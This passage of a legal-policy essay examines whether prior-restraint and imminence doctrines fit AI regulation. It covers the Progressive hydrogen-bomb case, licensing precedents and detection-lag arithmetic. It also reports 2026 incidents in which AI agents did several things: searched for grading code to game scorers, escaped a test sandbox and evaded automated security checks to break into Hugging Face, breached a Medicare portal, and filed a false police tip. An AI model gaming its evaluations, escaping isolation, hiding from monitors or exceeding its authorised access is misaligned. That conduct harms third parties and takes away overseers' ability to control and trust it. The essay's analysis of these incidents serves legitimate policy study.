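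Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because a country needs a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. But he found that the article could help a medium-sized nation move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example was a group of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their calculations on nuclear chain reactions. No nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, although the United States had first exploded one about 26 years earlier. Warren accepted that others would probably get it eventually. He thought delay could still matter a great deal, and cited Hitler's failure to get his V-1 and V-2 weapons working in time to change the outcome of the war.

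Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents described events three to twenty years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute specifically covered them. He also doubted that the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

He then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. Because of this "disparity of risk", he compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime and found that it met Stewart's standard.

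Before issuing the injunction, the judge gave the parties a few hours to agree to mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer as chair. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested a settlement, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not agree.

### How far "immediate" can stretch

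Warren's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the wording of the test he was applying. For Morland's article to cause a nuclear attack, a government without the bomb would have had to read it, recognise what was new in it, build the necessary industry, produce a weapon and decide to use it. Each step would have taken time, and several depended on free choices by foreign leaders. Stewart had required damage that would *surely* follow, but Warren wrote only that the article "could possibly" help such a country.

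He avoided this problem by treating the acceleration itself as the harm. A country that reads a useful secret is closer to the bomb that same day, even if it still needs ten more years. This argument has some merit, because revealing the sailing date in *Near* also does harm when the enemy learns it, before the torpedo hits. But almost any useful fact speeds somebody up, so the word "immediate" no longer excludes much. Brennan would surely have refused the injunction.

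Warren's disparity-of-risk reasoning has the same weakness as Hand's formula when the stakes are enormous, and he never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of a nuclear war. But his decision was more than panic, since he relied on an existing statute, blocked only the technical passages and heard detailed evidence about what the article added to the public record.

A judge in an AI case could often have better evidence than Warren had. He could not test whether the article would help a foreign weapons programme, so he had to choose between experts. Evaluators can give people with some scientific training a task that resembles part of making a weapon, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. Such an experiment can measure how much the model speeds up the work, whereas Warren had to guess how much the article would. It can't show whether anyone will use the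 model to attack.

### How publication elsewhere ended the case

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the secret was already public. Officials had declassified two government laboratory reports by mistake, and the reports had then sat for several years on open shelves in the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The government agreed that one of them contained all three concepts it regarded as the essential secret. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine had also printed articles that hinted at those concepts.

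Warren refused. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had found the reports, and he held that a clerical error did not put them in the public domain. He dismissed the press articles as speculation. A reader of the *Sentinel* would learn that bomb designers "may have" used a certain mechanism, whereas Morland accurately explained how all the parts worked together. Warren was right that a confident, complete explanation is more useful than scattered guesses. But he did not change his decision even though the evidence that foreign governments could already have obtained the secret had grown much stronger since March.

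The injunction bound only the magazine, its editors, its writer and people acting for them. By suing, the government drew attention to the secret and signaled that Morland had got something important right, and other amateurs tried to work it out. One of them, a computer programmer named Charles Hansen, explained his understanding of the bomb in a long letter. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed it in September, and the government dropped the case.

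The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, so no higher court ever judged Warren's reasoning. The Progressive ran the article as its November cover story. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion continues to provide precedent on classification. Other judges may find the opinion persuasive, but as a ruling by one district judge, it does not bind them.

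The injunction delayed one article for about six months and probably drew more attention to the subject than the article alone would have. No harm is known to have resulted from the publication. North Korea claimed to test a hydrogen bomb in 2017, nearly four decades later, but there is no public evidence that Morland's article helped it. Warren may still have judged the risk correctly, because unlikely disasters usually don't happen. But the case suggests that restraining an idea is likely to fail if many capable people are already close to working it out.

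Model weights differ from ideas in that respect. Hansen could reconstruct the principles of the bomb at home by reading and thinking, but nobody can deduce billions of trained numbers that way. A competitor would have to steal them or train its own model. An order against publishing weights might therefore remain effective longer than the order against Morland did, at least until another developer releases something comparable. The methods for training a model are much more like Morland's article, because researchers in several countries work on the same problems and an American order would silence only the Americans.

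### Licensing systems that survive

The presumption against prior restraint does not rule out every system in which people need permission first. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him for not asking. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) without forbidding film licensing altogether. A state could require distributors to submit films in advance if it followed certain procedures:

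- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is protected.
- The censor must, within a short and definite period, either grant the licence or go to court. Any ban before a judge rules may only preserve the existing state of affairs, and only briefly.
- The system must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

Maryland's system met none of these conditions. If the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade the judge. As the Supreme Court noted, the ban stayed in force until the proceedings ended, "however protracted" they were, and the state could convict him for showing a film that no court had ever found obscene.

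Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rules to Chicago in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968). The city's process took 50 to 57 days before anyone went to court, which the Court held was too long. Chicago also did not provide for a quick ruling by the trial judge.

Later cases relaxed these rules for licences that do not involve judging what someone wants to say. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), about licences for sexually oriented businesses, the leading opinion dropped the requirement that the city start the lawsuit. A business that needs a licence to open at all has a strong incentive to sue for it, whereas a cinema refused permission for one film may show another. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit rule for large gatherings in parks, which applied to picnics and protests alike, did not need the *Freedman* procedures. It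 needed only standards clear enough for a court to check whether officials had followed them.

Both relaxations would help a government that wanted to license AI models. A company that has spent heavily on training has a strong reason to sue if an agency refuses it a licence. A rule based on the size of a training run would also be about as content-neutral as a rule based on the size of a gathering. A rule based on what the model can tell people would be harder to defend as neutral.

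### Why approving a drug is not censorship

The Food and Drug Administration forbids companies to sell a new drug until they have shown that it is safe and effective. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. Both reviews can take years, and the applicant has to prove its case. Both systems would probably fail the *Freedman* rules if those rules applied to them.

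The rules on prior restraint don't apply because a pill and an aeroplane are not expression. A prior restraint forbids a communication, while these agencies judge how a product behaves in the body or in the air. A company is free to publish what it learned from testing its drug while the FDA decides.

Regulators' power over a product does not fully extend to what people say about it. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit threw out the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for uses the FDA had not approved. The government could control the drug's sale, but the court declined to read the law as criminalizing truthful promotion of a lawful use.

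Salib, Rozenshtein and Bloomfield argue in Lawfare that a rule on releasing weights concerns only what the weights enable. If so, a licence for a model resembles a licence for a drug. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot, which works mostly by producing sentences. An inspector has to judge a chatbot's words to decide whether its answers are dangerous, while checking whether a drug causes liver failure requires no such judgment. The comparison is much stronger for a model that controls a laboratory robot or finds and attacks flaws in computer networks.

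Courts have rejected at least one attempt to extend the doctrine of prior restraint to a rule about technology. Federal copyright law forbids people to bypass digital locks on films, books and software, with exemptions that the government reviews every three years. A computer science professor and an inventor argued that the law was a prior restraint because they needed an exemption before they could do their work. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), Pillard, writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected that claim and an argument that the law was too broad. The plaintiffs had dropped their narrower claims and were asking the court to strike the rule down for everybody, which is always difficult, so the decision does not rule out a more specific challenge.

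### Classifying research and licensing models

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) compares two proposals for controlling advanced AI. One would classify AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons data. The other would require developers to obtain approval before releasing a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that published the paper, describes it as a starting point and says the subject lies outside its team's expertise.

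Mark concludes that classifying privately conducted research would lead to classic prior restraints. Classification alone would not stop anyone from publishing. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers obtained them, and the government still had to ask a court to prevent publication. Prosecuting researchers afterwards is not a reliable alternative, because a trial can reveal more of the secret. The government would therefore have to seek injunctions and meet Stewart's standard, which Mark thinks it could do only with hard evidence. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but when Mark wrote, nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI on any such scale.

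That comparison is slightly off, because the dispute in 1979 was over how much the article would help someone build a bomb, and no one doubted the bomb's power. With AI research, both the usefulness of a paper and the danger of what it helps build are in question. A paper on a faster way to train models might contribute to a catastrophe, to a better medical scanner, or to nothing, and its authors may not know which. Linking a finished model to a particular danger is much easier than linking a research paper to one.

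The government can avoid much of this problem when people agree to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an order taking a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the advance review he had promised to accept. A similar condition in a research contract would bind the scientists who signed it, but not a company that takes no government money.

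Licensing looks more promising to Mark. If models or their outputs are expression, an approval system is still a prior restraint, but courts could uphold it if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and the burden of proof on the government. Mark adds that courts might not require these procedures at all if the safety tests were neutral about content. The tests would check for dangerous conduct, such as deceiving operators or seeking power, and not for the opinions a model expresses.

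Mark sets out a reasonable reply from critics. Most tests of a language model consist of reading what it writes, so a court might well call them content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Training a model to pass safety tests can also unintentionally change its political leanings. Mark suggests reducing the first problem by defining the prohibited capabilities precisely, perhaps by borrowing from AI companies' existing safety policies. Better understanding of training might reduce the unintended political changes, but an agency would need that understanding before it set its rules.

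Mark argues, relying on *Holder*, the decision on training for terrorist groups, that even under strict scrutiny the government would not have to show imminent harm. Courts may be more receptive to this argument for biological weapons than for a model escaping human control, a risk some judges could find too abstract. The earlier reservations about *Holder* apply here too.

### Building the safeguards in from the start

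In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech, because it is unclear how courts will decide that question. Vagle thinks the matter is urgent because more Americans are using models with published weights.

The proposal is attractive because adding unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than omitting required ones. If a legislature adds the safeguards and courts later hold that weights are not speech, the government loses little more than some administrative freedom. If the legislature omits them and courts hold that weights are speech, a judge may strike down the whole system, possibly while a dangerous model is awaiting a decision. The safeguards would also limit abuse by officials, which is a good reason to have them even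 if the Constitution doesn't require them.

The *Freedman* procedures raise a difficulty for weights that they did not raise for films. Suppose the agency has 30 days to decide and misses the deadline. If silence counts as permission, an understaffed office could allow the release of weights that nobody can recall, whereas a city that wrongly allowed a film could still prosecute the exhibitor and stop the next showing. If silence counts as refusal, the law has the same flaw as Maryland's. The best answer is probably to follow *Freedman* and make the agency go to court by the deadline, keeping the weights unpublished for a short time while a judge decides.

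Thirty days may still be too short to test a powerful model properly, yet the Supreme Court thought 50 days too long for a film. A legislature could help by having the agency start testing before the developer is ready to publish, so that most of the work is done when the review period begins. Courts might also allow more time for a model than for a film, because there is more to examine and more at stake. During the delay, a large company could keep selling access to the model over the internet, but a university group that only publishes weights would have no such alternative, so the delay would hurt it more.

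In spring 2026, the White House was already discussing a system without these features. It considered an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives, which would have looked at procedures for vetting models before release, possibly including a formal government review. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* welcomes a formal regime in principle, if it covers only the largest models of the leading laboratories and is hard to abuse. It objects to improvised decisions, where nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are worried about security or retaliating.

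Informal pressure can amount to a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors letters that listed books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional. An agency that persuades a developer to withhold a model by hinting at consequences could face the same objection, if the model counts as speech.

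### One release under each standard

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights next week. Government tests show that the model helps people with a science degree complete several hard steps in making a dangerous virus. Officials estimate a one in 100 chance that publication would lead to an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, most likely after a year or two.

The government can't meet the incitement test, because the developer isn't urging anyone to do anything. It can't get an injunction under Stewart's standard either, because the harm must "surely" happen and this one has a 1 percent chance. Yet at these odds Hand's formula would justify the $2 billion delay in the earlier example. Even if officials were certain of the epidemic, they would still have to argue that the harm was "immediate". Warren would probably say that the damage occurs next week, when the weights get out and can't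 be recovered, and Brennan would point to the year or two before anyone falls ill.

A licensing agency would have a much better chance of stopping the release. If the statute names this capability as a ground for refusal, the agency has to prove what its own tests found, but not that an attack is certain or when it will come. The legislature would already have judged the capability too dangerous to publish. That is close to what New York did with revolutionary advocacy in *Gitlow*, and it is the main reason to insist on a short, specific list of capabilities and on a court's power to review the agency's tests.

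| | Incitement test | Classic prior restraint standard | Licensing safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | The government acts after someone speaks. The lawless action must be imminent. | The government acts before publication. The damage must follow directly and immediately. | The government acts before release. The harm need not be imminent, but the agency and the court must decide quickly. |
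| Burden of proof | The prosecution must prove intent, likelihood and imminence beyond reasonable doubt. | The government must overcome a heavy presumption and show that the damage will surely occur. | The agency must justify a refusal in court. If the rule is neutral about content, the applicant may have to start the case. |
| Kind of evidence | The words, the audience and the circumstances | Specific proof of what publication would cause, usually from officials and experts | Test results that the agency compares with published criteria |

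## Harms that are hidden, that depend on capability, or that appear after release

In the example of the dangerous virus, officials knew what the model could do a week before its release because they had tested it themselves. An imminence rule depends on warnings like that. In the case for the rule, premise 3 is that the harms that matter would become visible in time for a government to act, and premise 2 is that the reasons for demanding imminence in speech cases also hold for AI.

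Speech usually gives some warning of the harm it might cause. People who want to start a riot have to tell the rioters, so the police can often hear about it too. But nobody announces a fault inside a model or an ability that no model has yet acquired.

### Three kinds of harm

A *latent harm* is one whose cause is already present in a model but has not yet become apparent. OpenAI found an example in its own records in 2026. During one training run, its models searched more and more often for hidden files and for the code that graded their work, and the training process rewarded them for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why a model that came partly from that run later broke into other people's computers. The company measured the trend only afterwards, and the habit harmed nobody outside the company during training.

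A *capability-dependent harm* becomes possible only once models have a certain capability. Until April 2026, no AI model had completed a British government test that simulates an attack on a company network. An official assessing the danger in 2025 could reasonably have called it remote.

A *harm found late* has begun, and may have ended, before anyone who could respond knows about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system. The agency that runs the portal found out in September.

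One model can produce all three kinds of harm, but each causes a different problem for an imminence rule. A latent harm may give no sign. A capability-dependent harm gives a sign only if somebody tests each new model for the relevant ability. When a harm is found late, evidence of it already existed, often in the developer's logs, but nobody had read it.

### How much warning is enough

Suppose the first sign of a danger appears on day 0 and the harm happens on day W. Someone with the power to act has to notice the sign and understand it, which takes L days. This is the detection lag. That person then has to decide what to do, obtain any legal authority needed and make the remedy work, which takes another R days. This is the response time. The response prevents the harm only if

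W > L + R

Waiting for a visible danger is safe only if the warning period, minus the time officials take to notice the danger, is longer than the time they need to respond. If a danger gives 30 days' warning and officials take 21 days to notice it, they have nine days left to respond.

An imminence rule adds another condition. It forbids officials to act until the harm is close, say within the last D days. However early they notice the danger, they can't start before day W − D, so they also need

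D > R

If a court order and a shutdown take three days, but the law treats only harms expected within two days as imminent, officials will always act too late, even if they saw the harm coming from the start. The Supreme Court has never said how many days "imminent" covers. In Hess v. Indiana, it found Gregory Hess's "later" too indefinite, though he could easily have meant that evening. A legislature could avoid the problem by defining "imminent" to cover at least as much time as its officials need to act.

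The table applies the first condition to an invented case in which a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers and carries it out 30 days after the first suspicious conversation. For weights that a test flagged before publication, the 30 days end on the publication date instead of the date of the attack.

| Situation | Warning (W) | Detection lag (L) | Response time (R) | Result |
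| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model served online. Staff read the alert within two days. | 30 days | 2 days | 3 days | 25 days to spare |
| Model served online. The company finds the conversation in a later review. | 30 days | 54 days | 3 days | 27 days too late |
| Weights not yet published. A test reveals the danger. | 30 days | 2 days | 14 days, for a court order | 14 days to spare |
| Weights already published. Police learn of the plan. | 30 days | 2 days | Recall is impossible | Always too late for a recall |

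When a model runs on the company's servers, the company can switch it off quickly, so the outcome depends on how long it takes to detect the misuse. But closing the criminal's account helps only if he still needs the model. If he already has a complete method, the police need to find him, which may take much longer than three days.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals can run the model on their own machines, so officials usually have no usage logs to read, and an order to the developer no longer works. If the law requires the attack itself to be imminent, it therefore forbids officials to act until such an order is useless. Officials may be able to act in time if imminent publication is enough, but only when someone tests the model before release.

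Officials also have to choose a rule before they know how much warning (W) a danger will give. Suppose nine out of ten dangers give 30 days' warning and the tenth gives four. A government that needs five days to notice and respond will stop nine and miss one. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how bad the missed harm is, so officials have to do the kind of weighing that Hand's formula requires.

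### How fast new abilities arrive

The amount of warning before a capability-dependent harm depends on how quickly models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it roughly tenfold in a year.

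A government that tested models every six months would therefore find each time that they could handle tasks about three times as long as before, so a reassuring result in January would be poor evidence about a model released in July.

The most direct evidence on a dangerous ability comes from cyberattacks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and that the network had no active defences. A later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts and also got through a simulated industrial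 control system that no earlier model had got through, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for its hardest network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Its staff had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The models ran with their safeguards off and faced no live defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. Even so, complete success on the hardest network came only about eight months after the first success on the easier one.

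Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a sharp rise between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Success at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware rose from 17 to 39 percent on hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

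The institute itself underestimated how quickly AI cyber capabilities would improve. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Officials who relied on the first estimate would have expected a fourfold increase in task length to take 16 months, whereas the second implied a little over nine.

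*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is more informative than a written test because it measured practical laboratory performance. It suggests that a model can match top virologists on the troubleshooting test from the biosecurity survey without making a beginner much more dangerous. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, it did not study trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

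The difference between hacking and laboratory work may come partly from how models are trained. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A computer can usually check at once whether a break-in has worked, while a laboratory procedure may take days to fail. If this explanation is right, officials should expect less warning of dangerous hacking than of dangerous help with biology.

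METR's own results show the same unevenness. When it asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. METR's chart doesn't measure whether AI may soon replace much of the office workforce, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share it as a sign of that.

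*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own work, at 80 percent success. The extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon do whole research jobs by itself. It is a weaker reason to doubt the British institute's hacking results, because the institute measured complete attacks instead of extrapolating from shorter tasks.

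Forecasters have trouble predicting even METR's measure. In January 2026, when the best model's figure was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. The uncertainty range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, but on a harder set of tasks, so that figure doesn't show whether the January forecast or the March correction was closer. A law that required everyone to agree on a model's ability before taking effect would be delayed for a long time.

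Caplan's claim that existing language models pose no clear and present danger may have been right about the models he had in mind, but such a claim soon goes out of date as new models appear. An imminence rule can deal with this only if officials test each new model promptly and are allowed to act on the results before anyone misuses it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. They were trying to learn how the test scored them so they could trick the scorer. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

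Signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent used that store to reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. A team inside the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not understand what it meant. On 4 July the agents' heavy use took the store out of service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route of attack and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board.

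By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the following day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly a day later.

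Under the timing condition, the failure was late detection. The break-in on 11 July came 46 days after the unauthorized internet access on 26 May. That was enough warning for a company that could respond in a day, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert that led to an effective response. But that alert came 54 days after the unauthorized access, eight days after the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The agents had evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, so more human reading of the logs might have helped.

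A government bound by a strict imminence rule would probably have failed to prevent the break-in even with full access to those logs. The May note about a missing file threatened nobody. By 10 July, when an agent shared the stolen credentials, an official could have shown that an attack was likely and close. But the break-in came the next day, and few agencies can establish the facts, get an order and enforce it overnight.

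In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent working inside the company without the usual safeguards had the ordinary task of researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

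OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It told the agency, Services Australia, on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency opened the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response when the government made the breach public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

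In the third case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, saying it had seen someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. WKSN's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it, but the department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

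Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic learned of one of the cases, from January, only after it found an overlooked set of records in August.

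| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Time unnoticed by the developer | When the victim knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face break-in | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Within days, from its own monitoring |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 11 September, 84 days after the breach |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October, 81 days after the tip |
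| Early Claude Opus 4.6 test | January | August or early September | At least six months | After Anthropic found it |

These figures probably understate the problem, because they cover only incidents that somebody found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely, and the wider search found nothing else as serious. The size of that search is reassuring about what remains hidden at Anthropic. Most of the searching began only after the Hugging Face attack, which shows that a company can find incidents quickly once it decides to look.

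None of these incidents came close to the catastrophes that most worry governments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the cases it reviews, including forms wrongly submitted to real websites, had minimal real-world impact. The same delays would matter far more if an agent reached a hospital's control systems.

### What takes the place of more speech

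Brandeis wanted the state not to restrict dangerous speech while there was still time to answer it with more speech. Premise 2 needs a comparable way to respond to the dangers of AI.

The closest equivalent is repairing software. After the July attack, Hugging Face closed the two routes through which the agents had entered, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Governments can also look for flaws before an attacker does. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British government bodies DSIT and NCSC, describes weekly sessions at which specialists used the newest models to find and fix flaws in the government's public code. Unlike a counter-argument, a repair works whether or not the attacker is willing to listen. But OpenAI's repairs in early July closed one route and left another open, which the agents found by the day the rebuild was complete.

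Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, which it ran on its own machines.

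That episode complicates the case for restricting published weights early, because the defenders depended on a model with published weights and a ban would have slowed them down. Attackers can download the same model, and OpenAI expects openly published models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Whether wide access helps more than it hurts depends on whether defenders or attackers can act faster. Services Australia took a day and a half to open an email, whereas a well-staffed technology company may be able to repair a flaw within hours.

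The third possibility is punishment afterwards, on which speech law relies heavily. It can deter a fraudster who uses a chatbot and fears prison. It does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, and the Hugging Face case had no human attacker. Victims and campaigners can still sue the developer, as the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has done over that attack. The threat of damages gives a large company a reason to be careful, but damages can't reverse the worst harms.

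Dangerous biological information leaves the least room for a response, because people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. In 2020, even with enormous effort and money, scientists took about 11 months to go from the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus to an authorised vaccine. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is much quicker, and the surveyed experts expected it to help, but it has to be in place before an attacker orders the DNA.

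The analogy with counter-speech is weakest here because a person can answer a bad argument the same day, while most defences against a dangerous model take months to prepare. They help only if work starts while the harm is still distant. An imminence rule would still let a government fund that work early. But if the rule barred the government from making AI companies prepare, for instance by keeping logs or testing new models, it would take away much of the preparation time that was supposed to justify waiting.

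### Reasons to wait anyway

Some past alarms about AI were wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The leading companies did not adopt the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023, and the models they have since released have not caused a catastrophe. If a government had imposed either restriction by law, it would have found it hard to show afterwards that the restriction had prevented any harm.

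These examples justify asking for evidence about a particular ability, but they don't show that the evidence will arrive in time. The warning about GPT-2 was also more premature than foolish, since people now use its much stronger successors to write spam and propaganda.

Another argument for waiting is that harm arises when someone uses a model, so governments should address it at that point. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. A model that writes a business email has no information about whether the sender will attach a malicious link. Restricting the model would hurt every honest user, whereas email filters and fraud laws target the criminal. The argument is strong where harmful use looks like ordinary use and society already has defences at the point of attack. It is also consistent with the biology trial, in which access to a capable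 model was not enough for novices to succeed.

The 2026 incidents partly support this view too. All of them happened during internal work or testing, so a ban on releasing the models would not have prevented any of them. Better isolation, closer monitoring and faster notice to victims would have helped more, and a government can require those without stopping a model's development.

People who argue that harm arises in use usually have in mind a human using a released model, which leaves a gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no user who wanted the attack, and the police tip came from a company's own exercise. Public defences at the point of use can't respond quickly to activity that only the developer can see. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web points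 out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that led the July attack.

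## How laws on other dangers define "imminent"

A legislature can define "imminent" broadly enough to give officials time to act. Congress did this for workplaces in 1970 and for pesticides in 1972. The word has other meanings in pollution law and the law of self-defence, and it now appears in the AI laws of three states.

### Workplaces

When a federal inspector finds a hazard in an American workplace, the employer usually gets a citation with a deadline for fixing it. If the employer contests the citation in good faith, the time allowed for fixing the hazard doesn't start until a review commission issues its final order. That can take months or years, and a trench with no supports may collapse on workers before then.

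The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 provides a faster procedure for imminent dangers. Under section 13, set out in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a federal judge can order an employer to remove a danger and keep workers away in the meantime. The judge can do this if there is good reason to think the danger could kill or badly injure someone "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" through ordinary enforcement.

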